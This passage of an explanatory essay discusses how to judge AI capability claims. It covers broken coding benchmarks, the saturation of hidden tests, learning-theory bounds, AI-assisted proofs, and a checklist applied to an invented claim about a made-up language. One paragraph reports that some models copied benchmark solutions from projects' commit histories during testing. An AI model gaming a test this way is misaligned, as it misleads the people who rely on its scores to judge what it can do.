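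A score of 80.3% means a model solved about 587 problems, but the engineers counted only 482 sound problems in the whole test. At least 105 of the solved problems were therefore broken. Lenient tests, which an incomplete repair could pass, were the fault the engineers named most often in about 69 problems. That leaves at least 36 that the model solved despite overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have had help.

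A model can also solve a test problem by looking up the answer during the test, which is neither recall from training nor learning from the prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. This copying would show up in the record of a model's actions but not in a search of the training data.

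OpenAI did not name a replacement, but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Such benchmarks would do more to prevent leaks than to fix grading. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 still reports 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, and 67.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. Anthropic read the failed DeepSWE attempts and found that the hidden tests had rejected some valid work there too.

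Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with an audit trail describing how people reviewed the benchmark, any unstated requirements in its tests, what its makers did about leaks, and how models score on any cleaner part of it. He notes that OpenAI didn't publish either audit's verdicts on individual problems, so outsiders can't calculate scores on the cleaner part.

### Why hidden questions may not keep a test useful

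Keeping the questions secret seems an obvious remedy for leaks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for its effect in a study of 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart and their scores are close to the highest that anyone has observed. Their measure compares the top score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth-highest, *s*<sub>5</sub>:

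saturation = exp(−((*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / SE)<sup>2</sup>)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The result is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE. Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as if a test with *N* questions had only √*N*, because very large benchmarks would otherwise dominate the results.

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%. With an effective size of 20 questions, the standard error is 0.104 and saturation is 0.79, which counts as high. With all 400, the standard error is 0.023 and saturation is 0.01. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The number of benchmarks counted as saturated therefore depends heavily on which question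 count is used.

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 benchmarks and rated it high or very high in 29. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions hidden made no meaningful difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent it.

However, only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions. If hidden and public benchmarks saturate equally often, the chance that none of the four would be saturated is about 7% (0.52<sup>4</sup>). So even if none had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for significance. The study gives no sign that hiding questions helps, but it could not have detected anything short of a very large effect.

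It did find that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and gave ARC-AGI as an example. That example is now out of date, because Anthropic's September card lists scores between 96.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for four models.

Scores on a hidden test could rise because models have improved at the underlying skill, because developers have trained them on similar tasks, or for both reasons. The table shows the results expected under each explanation on three further tests, and includes memorised questions for comparison.

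| Explanation | New questions in the same format | The same skill in an unfamiliar format | Lead over older models after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | Large drop | Large drop | Likely to vanish on new questions |
| Training on similar tasks | Little drop | Large drop | Mostly vanishes |
| A better general skill | Little drop | Little drop | Usually remains |

A hidden test only provides new questions in the same format, and the last two explanations predict the same result on those questions. Hidden tests could therefore saturate even if no questions leaked. Semantic duplicates make scores even harder to interpret, because a model can train on the method behind a hidden question without anyone having seen the question.

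There is a theoretical case for real improvement. Roth (2026), in *Why don’t machine learning research agents overfit?*, argues that AI research agents, like human researchers, find strategies simple enough to fit in a few tokens, which leaves no room to memorise a benchmark. A standard result in learning theory shows why short descriptions help. If a strategy takes *b* bits to describe and the test has *N* questions, then with 95% probability

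test score − score on new questions ≤ √((*b* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*N*)

A strategy of six tokens takes about 100 bits, so its score on a test of 10,000 questions can overstate its performance on new questions by at most six percentage points. This limit helps explain why researchers can keep reusing a benchmark to choose between methods without being misled much. It doesn't give the same assurance about a finished model, whose billions of weights can store a great many answers. It also covers only questions from the same source as the test, so it can't show that the skill carries over to other tasks.

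Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the studies of equal preparation, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress anyway, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Both explanations probably play a part. Equal preparation removed most of newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K, which points to practice, but practice alone can't easily explain how few moves GPT-6 Astra needed in the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games.

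### Unsolved problems as tests

An unsolved problem, like the Erdős conjecture that AI disproved in May 2026, has no published solution for a model to recall. If the answer is a proof that a computer checks step by step, a correct answer also can't be marked wrong for differing from someone else's.

The most famous example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

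According to Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Their proof is overwhelming evidence of Claude's present ability, at least with an expert's help.

It is hard to tell from one proof how often the model would succeed on other problems. A system that solves one famous problem out of ten it tries is far more dependable than one that solves one out of a thousand, but the proof would look the same. Measuring the success rate requires fixing the list of problems in advance and counting the failures.

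The proof also does not show that Claude learned the necessary skill from the prompt. Claude had learned a great deal of mathematics in training, and a new proof can consist entirely of known techniques. To find out what the prompt contributed, researchers could have the same model work on the problem without Alpöge's guidance, or restart it at intervals without the notes from its earlier attempts. If it did much worse, that would mean Claude had originally learned something it needed from the guidance or the notes.

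OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is a clearer case of a new result that rests on older work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in the committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

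Because the proof builds on earlier work, recombination describes it more naturally than learning a new skill from the prompt. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so this doesn't make the result less impressive. We can't tell from the finished proof whether the model knew the earlier work from training or read it while solving the problem.

One could test learning directly with a mathematical method that appeared after the model's training cutoff and a set of modest unsolved problems to which it might apply. The model would attempt every problem both with and without the paper that explains the method. If it solved more problems with the paper, and the additional solutions used the method, that would be good evidence that it had learned the method from the paper.

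### A checklist applied to one claim

In an invented example, a developer announces that its model can learn any technical system from the manual. The evidence is that the model scored 84% on 200 short programming tasks in Brindle, a made-up language, with the Brindle manual in the prompt.

1. Decide what kind of claim it is. The developer is claiming that the model can learn new skills when shown them, and that this holds for every technical system. The score of 84% directly supports only the claim that the model can now write short Brindle programs with the manual at hand.

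2. Check the tasks and the grading, including answers that passed. Reviewers find 20 faulty tasks. Ten rejected correct programs and ten accepted incomplete ones. Without these, the model has solved 158 of 180 tasks, or 88%.

3. Find out what the model could have seen or looked up. The developer wrote the manual after all training had ended, and the model had no web access during the test. It can't have memorised Brindle, but the language looks a lot like Python.

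4. Remove the teaching material and keep the instructions on how to answer. Without the manual, the model still solves 81 tasks, or 45%.

5. Separate the tasks on which old habits give the right answer. On 80 tasks, ordinary Python works in Brindle too, and the model solves 76 without the manual and 78 with it. On the other 100, Brindle's rules differ, and the model solves five without the manual and 80 with it. Nearly all the evidence of learning comes from these 100 tasks.

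6. Find out which part of the material helped. On the same 100 tasks, the model solves 74 with only the manual's sample programs and 52 with only its explanations. It can learn from either, but the samples teach it more.

7. Change the rules. A program creates ten new versions of Brindle with randomly chosen rules, and the model solves 71 of 100 tasks in them. The drop from 80 has a standard error of about six points, so it could be due to chance. The model doesn't depend on one lucky set of rules.

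8. Ask what the model practised and how the developer chose the result. The developer says it trained the model on thousands of artificial programming languages. The model therefore learned Brindle's rules from the prompt, but probably learned in training how to study a language manual. The developer also confirms that it ran the test once, with one attempt per task.

9. Test the claim where that practice should help less. The testers write a manual for an invented dance notation, and volunteers who read it answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The model answers 34 with the manual and 30 without it, a difference well within chance.

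10. Rewrite the claim to fit the results. Given a manual with sample programs, the model can learn most of the rules of a new language that resembles Python and use them in short programs. The developer has no evidence for "any technical system", and the dance notation is evidence against it.
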